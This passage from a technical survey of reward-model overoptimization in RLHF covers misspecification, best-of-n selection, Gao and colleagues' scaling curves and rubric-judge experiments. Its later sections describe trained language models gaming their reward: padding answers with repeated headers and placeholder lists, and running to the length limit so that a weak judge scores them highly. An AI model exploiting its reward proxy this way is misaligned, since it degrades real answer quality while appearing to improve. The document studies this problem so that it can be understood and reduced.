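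Real reward models are much more flexible than a linear function of output length. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a weighted sum of features that the network computes from the prompt and output, with 4,096 features in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Training adjusts the features as well as the weights. But the model can still represent only a limited family of functions, and if the training outputs barely vary in some property, their labels provide little information about how the score should change with that property.

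### Why unlimited data does not help

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same. With unlimited data, it need not cause errors. If some function in the model class matches true quality everywhere, and the training inputs cover the whole input space, enough data will identify that function. If no function in the class matches true quality, which is called misspecification, the fitted function is a compromise weighted toward the inputs that were common in training.

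Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this argument to reward models. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that best predict people's choices between outputs of the starting model, given unlimited comparisons. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that best predict their choices between outputs of the language model as it is now, some way into training. By definition, $\theta^\circ$ can do no better than $\theta^*$ on the current outputs, and usually it does worse as soon as the language model has changed. Further comparisons from the starting model bring the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target. (Their remedy reweights the old comparisons to resemble current outputs.)

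The argument depends on misspecification, meaning that the model class does not contain people's true reward function. If it did, the same parameters would be best for both sets of outputs. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it generally does not, which is plausible for human preferences, but their inequality does not show how large the resulting error is.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large it can get. They assume that some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, and that no input is more than $C$ times as likely in use as in training. For a function fitted by least squares to $N$ examples, they bound the mean squared error in use by a constant times

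$$C\varepsilon^2 + \frac{C \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions in the class and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The right-hand term comes from finite data and disappears as $N$ grows. The left-hand term doesn't depend on $N$ at all.

They also prove that least squares can do this badly. Suppose, for example, that the class contains two functions. The first is off by 0.1 everywhere. The second is exactly right on 96% of the training distribution and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 4%. Their mean squared errors in training are 0.01 and slightly less than 0.01, so least squares picks the second. If optimization then moves all outputs into the 4% region, the second function's mean squared error rises to almost 0.25, which is 25 times its training value. The first function's would have stayed at 0.01.

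In this case a different fitting method would help. Amortila and colleagues propose one that compares two candidate functions only on inputs where their predictions differ substantially, so that a function can't make up for a large error in one place with tiny gains everywhere else. With unlimited data, the method's error doesn't grow with $C$. No fitting method can find a good line in the length example, because every straight line is off by at least 0.5 somewhere between 0 and 2.

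### A small average error does not prevent a large loss

Misspecification alone makes some scores too high and others too low. Optimization makes the error one-sided because it favors outputs whose scores are too high. If true quality had curved upward with length, the fitted line would have underrated long answers, and best-of-$n$ would have chosen answers whose true quality was higher than their scores.

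*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that misspecification alone can produce the disappointment that Smith and Winkler derived from random error. In its example, a decision maker chooses a treatment level $t$ between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 to a maximum at some level $t_0$, then falls linearly back to 0 at $t = 1$. An analyst fits a line through the origin to unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over the whole range.

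The fitted line has slope $(1+t_0)/2$, with outcomes measured as fractions of the maximum. Because the line rises over the whole range, the analyst picks $t = 1$, expects an outcome of $(1+t_0)/2$ and gets 0. With $t_0 = 0.99$, the predicted outcome is 0.995. The line's mean squared error over the data is only 0.0033, or a typical error of about 0.06. Choosing $t$ at random would have given an average outcome of 0.5.

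Regret, the gap between the best achievable outcome and the one obtained, is as large as it can be here. One percent of the data lies above $t_0$, but that is too little to pull the line down. Moving $t_0$ closer to 1 makes the average error arbitrarily small without reducing the regret. A low error on the training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, even when that distribution includes the region where the model fails.

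A standard precaution against the optimizer's curse is to choose with one model and evaluate the choice with another, fitted to separate data. This works if the errors are random and unbiased, because the second model's errors are then unrelated to the choice. In this example, however, both models are the same line and predict 0.995, so the second model doesn't reveal the mistake. Trying $t = 1$ and observing the outcome would reveal it.

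Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop near $t = 1$ is contrived. They needed it because the example has only one input, and they argue that such errors arise more easily with many inputs. A model can then be unbiased on average and still overrate many combinations of inputs.

In the next example, the model is correctly specified, and the bias comes from regularization, which pulls a model's coefficients toward zero to prevent overfitting. Each person has a trait $x$, normally distributed with mean 0, and the outcome is $bx$ plus noise wherever the person is sent. Historically, almost everyone went to location B. The data therefore can't easily separate the general effect of $x$ from an extra effect of $x$ at B, and the regularized model assigns half of the effect to each. It predicts outcomes at B correctly, but at location A it predicts $bx/2$ instead of $bx$. People with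 negative $x$ then appear to do better at A in its predictions. Sending them there raises the predicted average outcome by about $0.2b$ but doesn't change the true average.

In this case, a systematic error in a thinly covered region produces a shortfall but no downturn, because sending people to A does them no harm. This is an exception to the usual pairing of random error with the shortfall and extrapolation failure with the downturn. The heavy-tailed case was the opposite exception, since random error caused a downturn there.

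Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to 43 locations, with employment chances set so that no assignment was better than any other. The standard evaluation method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. The simulation shows that the bias can be large in realistic conditions, but it can't isolate misspecification, because whether each simulated refugee found work was partly random.

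For language models, the average error over the starting model's outputs limits the error after selection, but only loosely. Best-of-$n$ makes no output more than $n$ times as likely, so the mean squared error among the outputs it selects is at most $n$ times that among the starting model's outputs. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 before selection, it can be as high as 1 at $n = 100$ and 3.2 at $n = 1{,}000$. Errors reach this limit only if they are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.

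Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no cleverer way of selecting outputs can escape this problem entirely. They measure how much an ideal model $\pi^*$ differs from the starting model $\pi_0$ by

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is large if good outputs are rare under the starting model. If the reward model's root mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is $\varepsilon$, then for any selection method there is a case in which it falls short of the ideal model by at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C^* = 100$, that is 0.25. On GSM8K, the math word problems, they also observed that best-of-$n$ with an OpenAssistant reward model first raised accuracy and then lowered it as $n$ grew.

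The theory takes the reward model as given, so it applies equally to errors from label noise and errors from a simple model class. It shows that errors matter more on outputs the starting model rarely produces, but it doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Rare outputs and impossible ones

The starting model can produce every output that optimization reaches, although researchers often call these outputs "off-distribution", which suggests a border between familiar and unfamiliar ones. Best-of-$n$ draws all its candidates from the starting model. Reinforcement learning also reaches only outputs that the starting model could produce. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, the softmax function, which language models use to turn their internal scores into probabilities, gives every possible output a probability above zero. But some outputs are so rare that no labeled dataset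 will include them.

Suppose a reward model is trained on 100,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs, the number Gao and colleagues used, and one in 100,000 of the starting model's outputs restates the question at length instead of answering it. The 200,000 outputs in the comparisons then include about two of these. When a developer runs best-of-$n$, at least one appears among the candidates for 1% of prompts at $n = 1{,}000$, 10% at $n = 10{,}000$ and 45% at $n = 60{,}000$. If the reward model overrates these outputs enough, one of them wins on every prompt where any appear.

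The same arithmetic applies to high-scoring outputs in general. For large $n$, about 63% of winners come from the top $1/n$ of the starting model's scores. At $n = 10$, roughly 20,000 of the 200,000 training outputs lie in that top fraction, but at $n = 10{,}000$ only about 20 do. Training examples in this range become steadily scarcer as $n$ grows, with no clear cutoff beyond which outputs are unlike the training data.

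A reward model trained on only twenty examples of high-scoring outputs may still score such outputs accurately if they are good for the same reasons as ordinary ones. If the reasons are different, so few labels would do little to correct the model.

Best-of-$n$ can make an answer at most $n$ times likelier, but reinforcement learning can increase its probability far more. If training raises the probability of each word in a 200-word answer from 10% to 90%, the whole answer becomes about $10^{190}$ times likelier. The answer was possible before training, but so unlikely that nobody would ever have sampled it.

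### Random error that grows where data are scarce

Scarce data also make random error larger. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 means they pick the worse option 27% of the time. These mistakes average out over 1,000 comparisons. But if the third option wins its only comparison, the best fit to the data puts its reward infinitely far above the first option's, and optimization converges on the third option, whose true reward is 0.

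If ten worthless options were each compared once with the best one, at least one of them would beat it 96% of the time. This failure requires both labeling mistakes and too few comparisons. Without mistakes, the best option would always win, and with 1,000 comparisons for every pair, the mistakes would hardly matter. Zhu and colleagues also note that, for any fixed mix of comparisons, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as data accumulate, which distinguishes this failure from misspecification.

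A larger example shows how such error affects best-of-$n$. Suppose that 99% of the starting model's outputs are of a common kind, with gold reward normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1. The other 1% are of a rare kind that is somewhat worse on average, with gold reward normally distributed around −1 with the same standard deviation. The reward model's error is normal with mean zero for both kinds, but its standard deviation is 0.3 for common outputs and 3 for rare ones. We would expect this tenfold difference if the labeled outputs were a random sample, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels and the common kind would have 99 times as many.

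The distribution of the highest of $n$ proxy rewards determines the share of winners that are rare and the average rewards. At a proxy reward of $p$, the expected gold reward is $p/1.09$ for a common output and $0.1p - 0.9$ for a rare one.

| $n$ | Winners of the rare kind | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.64 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 12% | 2.81 | 2.06 |
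| 1,000 | 56% | 4.37 | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 6.92 | −0.18 |

Selection works well up to $n = 100$. By $n = 1{,}000$, nearly half of the gain in gold reward is gone, and by $n = 10{,}000$ the average winner is worse than a random output. Almost every winner is then a rare output with a large positive error. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, since the reward model ranks pairs of common outputs correctly 91% of the time.

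Each explanation accounts for part of this downturn. The error is random in the sense that it has mean zero for both kinds of output, and a second reward model trained on fresh labels would overrate different rare outputs. But it is not the independent noise that the regressional account assumes. Gold reward collapses because optimization moves from well-covered outputs to poorly covered ones, as in the extrapolation account. Either removing the noise from the labels or collecting 100 times as many labels for rare outputs could prevent the collapse, so an experimenter who tried only one of these might conclude that they had found the cause.

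If rare outputs in this example were as good on average as common ones, the error would be independent of gold reward. Gold reward would still drop, to about 0.8 at $n = 10{,}000$, but could not fall below its starting level. Because the error among rare outputs is random, continued selection eventually raises gold reward again, and the winner's gold reward is back to about 0.2 at a million draws. In the length example, more selection only lowers gold reward further.

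A flexible model class can replace a systematic error with this kind of random error. A parabola has no systematic error in the length example, but suppose each label has noise with standard deviation 1. With 1,000 labels at random lengths between 0 and 0.8, the fitted parabola's typical error is about 0.05 within that range and 1.7 at $L = 2$. Errors there are as likely to be negative as positive, and 100 times as many labels would reduce the typical error to 0.17, whereas the straight line would be off by 2.5 however many labels were used.

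Theoretical work on overoptimization often focuses on this mixed kind of error. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute overoptimization to distribution shift together with uncertainty about the rewards of poorly covered outputs. Their method chooses outputs using pessimistic assumptions about reward, and its guarantee improves with more comparisons and worsens with thinner coverage. The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is in the model class, so it doesn't apply to errors like that of the straight line.

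### When a wrong score affects training

Some wrong scores do no damage. In best-of-$n$, a wrong score matters only if it changes which candidate wins. In reinforcement learning, its effect depends on what the language model currently produces. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyze the reinforcement learning case in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They focus on policy gradient methods, the algorithms developers normally use to train language models against a reward, and study a simplified setting with one prompt, a finite list of outputs and exact gradients.

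In the simplest version, where training on one output doesn't directly affect the internal scores of the others, the internal score that determines an output's probability grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big[\text{proxy}(y) - \text{average proxy}\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability and the average is over the language model's current outputs. An output gains ground only if it scores above average, and then in proportion to how likely it already is.

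A wrong score is therefore usually harmless if it is below average, because the language model moves away from that output anyway. The exception is an excellent output that the reward model wrongly scores low. A wrong score is also nearly harmless if the output is very unlikely. For example, if one output has probability 0.3 and scores 0.5 above average, and another has probability one in a million and scores 2 above average, the likely output gains 75,000 times faster.

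This is compatible with the idea that reward models fail on rare outputs, because an output's low probability limits the effect of those errors only temporarily. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on outputs with a low enough initial probability barely affect the result over a given training time, but that probability threshold shrinks exponentially as the training time gets longer. Real language models also generalize, so raising the probability of one output raises the probability of others that share its features. For example, training on somewhat long answers makes longer answers more likely, and a language model can move step by step toward outputs that it would never have sampled at the start. Best-of-$n$ doesn't shift gradually in this way, but low probability doesn't limit the effect of errors there either, since a single sampled output with a high enough score wins however unlikely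 it was.

The harmful errors are scores that are too high. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, training can converge on the bad output. A bad output with a middling score can also do harm if the language model is much more likely to produce it than the best output. Training then shifts probability toward the bad output first, and once nearly all the probability is there, the gradient almost vanishes and progress stalls.

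For the same reason, some reward errors speed up training. In one of their simulations, the best output has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. When the language model is more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one, training on the gold reward gets stuck on the mediocre output for a long time. This delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If the mediocre output is wrongly scored at −1, training goes straight to the best one. This benefit is specific to gradient training. In best-of-$n$, if the other scores are right, underrating a mediocre output can only make the result worse.

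The reward model is therefore not necessarily at fault when the gold reward stops rising. The proxy reward helps distinguish the cases, because it also levels off when training stalls in this way but keeps climbing during overoptimization.

Shang and colleagues tested whether the categories matter in practice by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, with another reward model supplying the gold reward. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that ignores ranking mistakes when every worse output scores below the language model's average. The adjusted version was usually better at predicting which reward models would raise gold reward most, but its correlation with the actual gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to outputs that the language model was likely to produce didn't consistently help. The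 theory identifies mistakes that are unlikely to matter, but here it explained only a small part of why some reward models trained better language models than others.

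## Overoptimization in experiments whose labels contain no noise

Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even when the reward models' training labels contained no errors. Their gold reward model decided every comparison in favor of the output with the higher gold reward, however small the difference. When they optimized against reward models trained on these comparisons, gold reward rose and then fell. Label noise is therefore not the only cause of overoptimization, and error-free labels are not enough to make a reward model safe to optimize.

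### How the experiment worked

All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on human-written answers, produced the pairs of outputs that the gold reward model labeled. Gao and colleagues trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They discarded two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance. They also tried drawing the labels at random instead of always favoring the better output, but reported only that the results were noisier.

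They then optimized the proxy reward in two ways: best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 60,000, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a reward model of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 both picked a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a sentence about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. Gold reward moves erratically on a single question, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The gold reward is the truth only because the experiment defines it that way, and here it ranks the sentence about potholes above the correct answer, "A sponge".

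The experiment shows that label noise is not necessary for a downturn. It doesn't show that label noise is harmless, because noise could still make the downturn come earlier or go deeper. (In AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulation of human feedback, the downturn seemed to need noisy labels, which is the opposite result.)

### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting model's average gold reward set to 0, they found that two formulas fit well:

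$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. In both formulas, $\beta$ causes the downturn. If $\beta$ were zero, gold reward would rise in a straight line.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which requires an $n$ of about 1,400. At $n = 60{,}000$ it is still 1.16, and it would not return to 0 until $n$ reached about 200 billion. If $\beta$ were 0.1 instead, the peak would be at an $n$ of about 200 billion, and no practical experiment would find a downturn.

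The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines more gently than the best-of-$n$ curve. It returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-$n$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the later results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or 10 nats.

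The square root has a simple explanation for best-of-$n$. If the proxy reward is normally distributed, the winner's expected proxy reward rises almost linearly with $d$. In standard deviations, it is 1.30 times $d$ at $n = 10$ and 1.34 times $d$ at $n = 10{,}000$. With independent normal error, gold reward also follows an almost straight line, with a slope equal to the proxy's slope times the shrinkage factor. The term $-\beta d^2$ measures the departure from that line.

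### How size and data changed the curves

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, so they tolerated more optimization. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size, so Gao and colleagues could hold it constant and use $\beta$ alone to explain the differences between sizes.

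More comparisons also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, though the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Larger reward models needed nearly as much data as smaller ones to pass this threshold, but generally improved faster after it.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the smallest datasets failed because training on them took too few steps. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one made no difference to gold reward, but a single pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as the four passes, did substantially better. The loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. These reward models were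 therefore limited by too little data rather than too few training steps. But all of them were still close to chance, so the test is weak evidence about what limits a reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons.

The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better outputs and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence and its shortfall was almost the same. With only two sizes tested, this is suggestive at best. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons give similar gold reward at $n = 1{,}000$, whether they reached that loss through size or data. If so, a reward model's errors on ordinary outputs are at least a good guide to its errors under selection.

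### Perfect labels still leave random error

Finite data cause error even when every label is right, and in a simple case this error is the independent noise described in the regressional account. Suppose each output has many independent, standard normal features, and gold reward is a weighted sum of them. The reward model is also a weighted sum of these features, so it could in principle match gold reward exactly. It learns its weights from correctly labeled comparisons.

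Think of the weights as a direction in space. With finitely many comparisons, many directions agree with every label, and the fitted direction will be off from the true one by some angle $\theta$. If both rewards have variance 1, then

$$\text{proxy} = \cos\theta \cdot \text{gold} + \sin\theta \cdot z$$

where $z$ is the sum of features along a direction perpendicular to the true one. Perpendicular sums of independent standard normal features are themselves independent, so $z$ has nothing to do with quality. Divided by $\cos\theta$, the proxy reward is gold reward plus independent normal noise, which is the regressional model exactly, with a shrinkage factor of $\cos^2\theta$. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly is off by 18 degrees. A second reward model trained on different comparisons would be off in a different direction, and with more comparisons the angle shrinks toward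 zero.

Gao and colleagues' experiment can therefore rule out label noise as a necessary cause of overoptimization, but it can't rule out random error, because another source of it remains.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much finite data limits the gain. In their model, gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and someone has $M$ error-free comparisons. These involve at most $2M$ outputs. Nothing is known about any other output, so its expected reward is just the average. The best anyone can do is pick the best of the compared outputs, which limits the expected gain to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$. A separate argument shows that no model within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its reward model. Combining the two, and writing $p$ for the fraction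 of all outputs that are possible answers to a given prompt, they prove

$$\text{gain in gold reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With $p = 1$, the data limit is $4.9\sigma$ for 100,000 comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ for a million, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only about a tenth. Increasing the KL divergence beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ gains nothing.

The bound explains a plateau but not a downturn. To prove that the limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each output at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Outputs outside the data get the average score, so optimization does not favor them. Average gold reward then equals average proxy reward for any language model that relies only on the comparisons. Bayesian reasoning corrects for regressional Goodhart in this way, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats it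 as the easiest kind to beat. A downturn requires a reward model that gives high scores to outputs without enough information to score them accurately. Real reward models can do this because they generalize from the outputs they were trained on, whereas Aouad and colleagues assume that the rewards of different outputs are unrelated.

They tested how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and again error-free labels. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded, for each, the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached for any $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy size, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ fit almost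 as well, at 99.0%, so it is less certain that the peak follows the square root of the logarithm than that it grows slowly with $M$. For the two larger sizes, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$.

Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Because larger datasets also had better coverage, we can't use the curve to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of random error shrinking as labels accumulate.

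### Do the coefficients measure the two causes?

Gao and colleagues attributed the two coefficients to different causes, but they ran no experiment to test this interpretation. The proxy reward is roughly a straight line in $d$, so they interpreted the gap between its slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They expected $\beta$ to come mostly from extremal Goodhart, and they took its decrease with reward-model size to be a smooth improvement in robustness. From this attribution they predicted that retraining the reward model on fresh labels would reduce only the $\beta$ part. If they were right, fitting a curve would show how much each cause contributes.

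Its starting point is doubtful because the slope of the proxy reward isn't constant. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. For best-of-$n$ it bends slightly downward, whereas a normally distributed proxy reward would bend slightly upward. Curves fitted at low KL divergence also underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL divergence.

Scale also matters, because Gao and colleagues multiplied each proxy by the constant that made its score differences best match the gold reward model's confidence on held-out pairs. In the normal model, this has nearly the same effect as multiplying by the shrinkage factor. For a reward model with a shrinkage factor of 0.5 and gold rewards with variance 1, the best constant is about 0.42, so the rescaled proxy would slightly underestimate the winner's gold reward and there would be no regressional shortfall. If the plotted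 gold reward uses the same scale as the confidence figures, any shortfall left after rescaling therefore has some other cause.

In the reinforcement learning formula, $\alpha$ is the gold reward at $d = 1$, where the logarithm is zero. It is nearly constant across reward-model sizes, which means only that optimizing against any of them gave about the same gold reward at 1 nat. $\alpha$ is not the initial slope, because the slope at distance $d$ is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which goes to infinity as $d$ goes to zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails near the origin, and say that alternatives with a finite slope there either extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

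Worse, the split depends on the unit of distance. If the unit is $c$ times as large, the same curve has a new $\alpha$ equal to $c(\alpha - \beta\log c)$. We can choose a unit that makes the logarithm, and therefore the $\beta$ term, zero at any distance we like. At distances below 1, the $\beta$ term adds to gold reward, so it can't be a measure of damage there. The best-of-$n$ formula has neither problem.

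Errors that are not random can lower $\alpha$ even for best-of-$n$. Gao and colleagues give an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then adds length without improving quality. This is causal Goodhart, which they expected to resemble the regressional kind, but the error is systematic, and a second reward model trained on fresh labels from the same source would probably make it too. Error-free labels also record only which output is better, not by how much. A reward model could rank every output correctly and still space its scores differently from the gold reward, which would create a shortfall.

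Some of the experiment's other results conflict with the normal model. In that model, average proxy reward determines average gold reward, provided that the method favors outputs only through their scores. Gao and colleagues found that at equal proxy reward, reinforcement learning had lower gold reward than best-of-$n$ early on but later reached a higher peak. They also found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without changing the gold reward. If the error were independent and normal, gold reward would have risen too, though by less than proxy reward. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL penalty result may depend on training settings, and reinforcement learning can change outputs in ways that the scores don't control. Still, the results suggest that the early part of the curve reflects more than regressional error.

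The interpretation of $\beta$ has a similar weakness, since a downturn can occur without random error or unfamiliar outputs. Suppose an answer has limited room for explanation ($a$) and examples ($b$), with $a + b \le 1$. Gold reward is $2a + b$, but the reward model swaps the weights and computes $a + 2b$. Starting from an empty answer, the fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to add two parts of examples for each part of explanation. Both rewards rise until the answer is full, at $a = 1/3$ and $b = 2/3$, where gold reward is 1.33. After that, the proxy reward can rise only if examples replace explanation, which takes it from 1.67 to 2 while gold reward falls to 1. The reward model makes the same mistake on every answer, including familiar ones, and the downturn begins because the answer has no room left. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops this geometric account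 for reinforcement learning in general.

When the paper appeared, a reader on an online forum objected that the effects should not separate so neatly into terms. Leo Gao replied that error satisfying the paper's assumptions about independent noise could be cleanly separated, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". That seems right, and it means the curves show a downturn but don't establish its cause. Independent normal error can't produce a downturn, but we can't determine from the fitted $\beta$ how much of the downturn is extrapolation failure.

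### Rewards that nobody learned from comparisons

Recent experiments with rubric-based reinforcement learning don't use a reward model fitted to comparisons. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, such as "states that the condition is rare after age 7". A general-purpose language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it accepts. This score serves as the proxy reward, and a stronger judge can supply the gold reward.

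In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from OpenAI. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to test questions kept out of training. With the largest language model on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600. The table shows gold scores in percent for all three model sizes.

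| Language model | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Each peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, so it is a little too high. That could explain part of the 3-point decline on medical questions but not the declines of 16 points or more in science. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift a curve without changing its shape. They concede they can't rule out errors in the gold judge that change as the answers change. Almost every configuration was also trained only once.

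*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with a panel of three strong judges as the reference. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the score it gave kept rising while the panel's leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the language model's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. When a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the reward, the HealthBench score rose to 0.319 by step 350 and stayed near that level.

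Both groups tested on prompts that were not used in training, which helps identify the cause. If the judge's errors were random from one answer to the next, a language model could not learn to benefit from them on new prompts, so it must have learned general habits that the judge overrates. Yang and colleagues describe answers from late in training that are full of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. In science, every late answer from the largest model trained in the standard way reached the length limit.

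The judge's mistakes also became more one-sided. On answers from an untrained language model, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. On answers from a model that Yang and colleagues had trained for 600 steps, it wrongly accepted 41.5% and wrongly rejected 2.5%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different language models, questions and reference judges. The one-sidedness suggests systematic error because it appears on new questions, where nobody selected among the answers. With selection, pure noise could also have produced it, since selection favors answers with positive errors.

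It is less clear whether this counts as extrapolation failure. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, in 35% it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. Mistakes became more frequent during training, but these shares barely changed. We would expect new kinds of mistakes if the language model had started producing answers on which the judge behaves differently. A subtler shift could have gone unnoticed, because the categories are broad and language models did the sorting. But the pattern fits a judge that had the same weaknesses throughout, which training exploited more and more often.

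A more accurate judge does not correct a flawed rubric. After a model was trained on medical prompts with the accurate judge, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The flaw in the rubric is an error in the goal given to the judge, comparable to labels that are consistently wrong.

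### The noise a rubric judge still has

A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, because it usually generates text by random sampling. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, using pairs chosen to be close in quality. On average, 13.3% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the majority verdict for that pair. The median was only 4%, so a few difficult pairs account for much of the inconsistency. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

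Averages are much steadier. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, used GPT-4o-mini to grade 200 items per task ten times and found that the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

This kind of noise can't explain the rubric results. Suppose the judge independently reversed each verdict with probability $e$. If the true share of criteria met is $g$, its average score is $e + (1 - 2e)g$. For any $e$ below one half, this rises and falls with $g$, so the judge's score could not keep climbing while true quality fell. At step 600, the gold judge accepted 48.7% of medical criteria. With $e = 0.13$, the training judge would have accepted 49%, but it accepted 87.7%, and it was grading at temperature zero.

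Noise that is redrawn for each verdict also affects training differently from a fixed error. A reward model that overrates an output does so every time the output appears, so reinforcement learning can keep reinforcing it. A judge that overrates an answer by chance will probably not do so the next time, and over many steps its random errors largely cancel. They would not cancel in best-of-$n$ with a single verdict per candidate, so luck would partly determine the winner.

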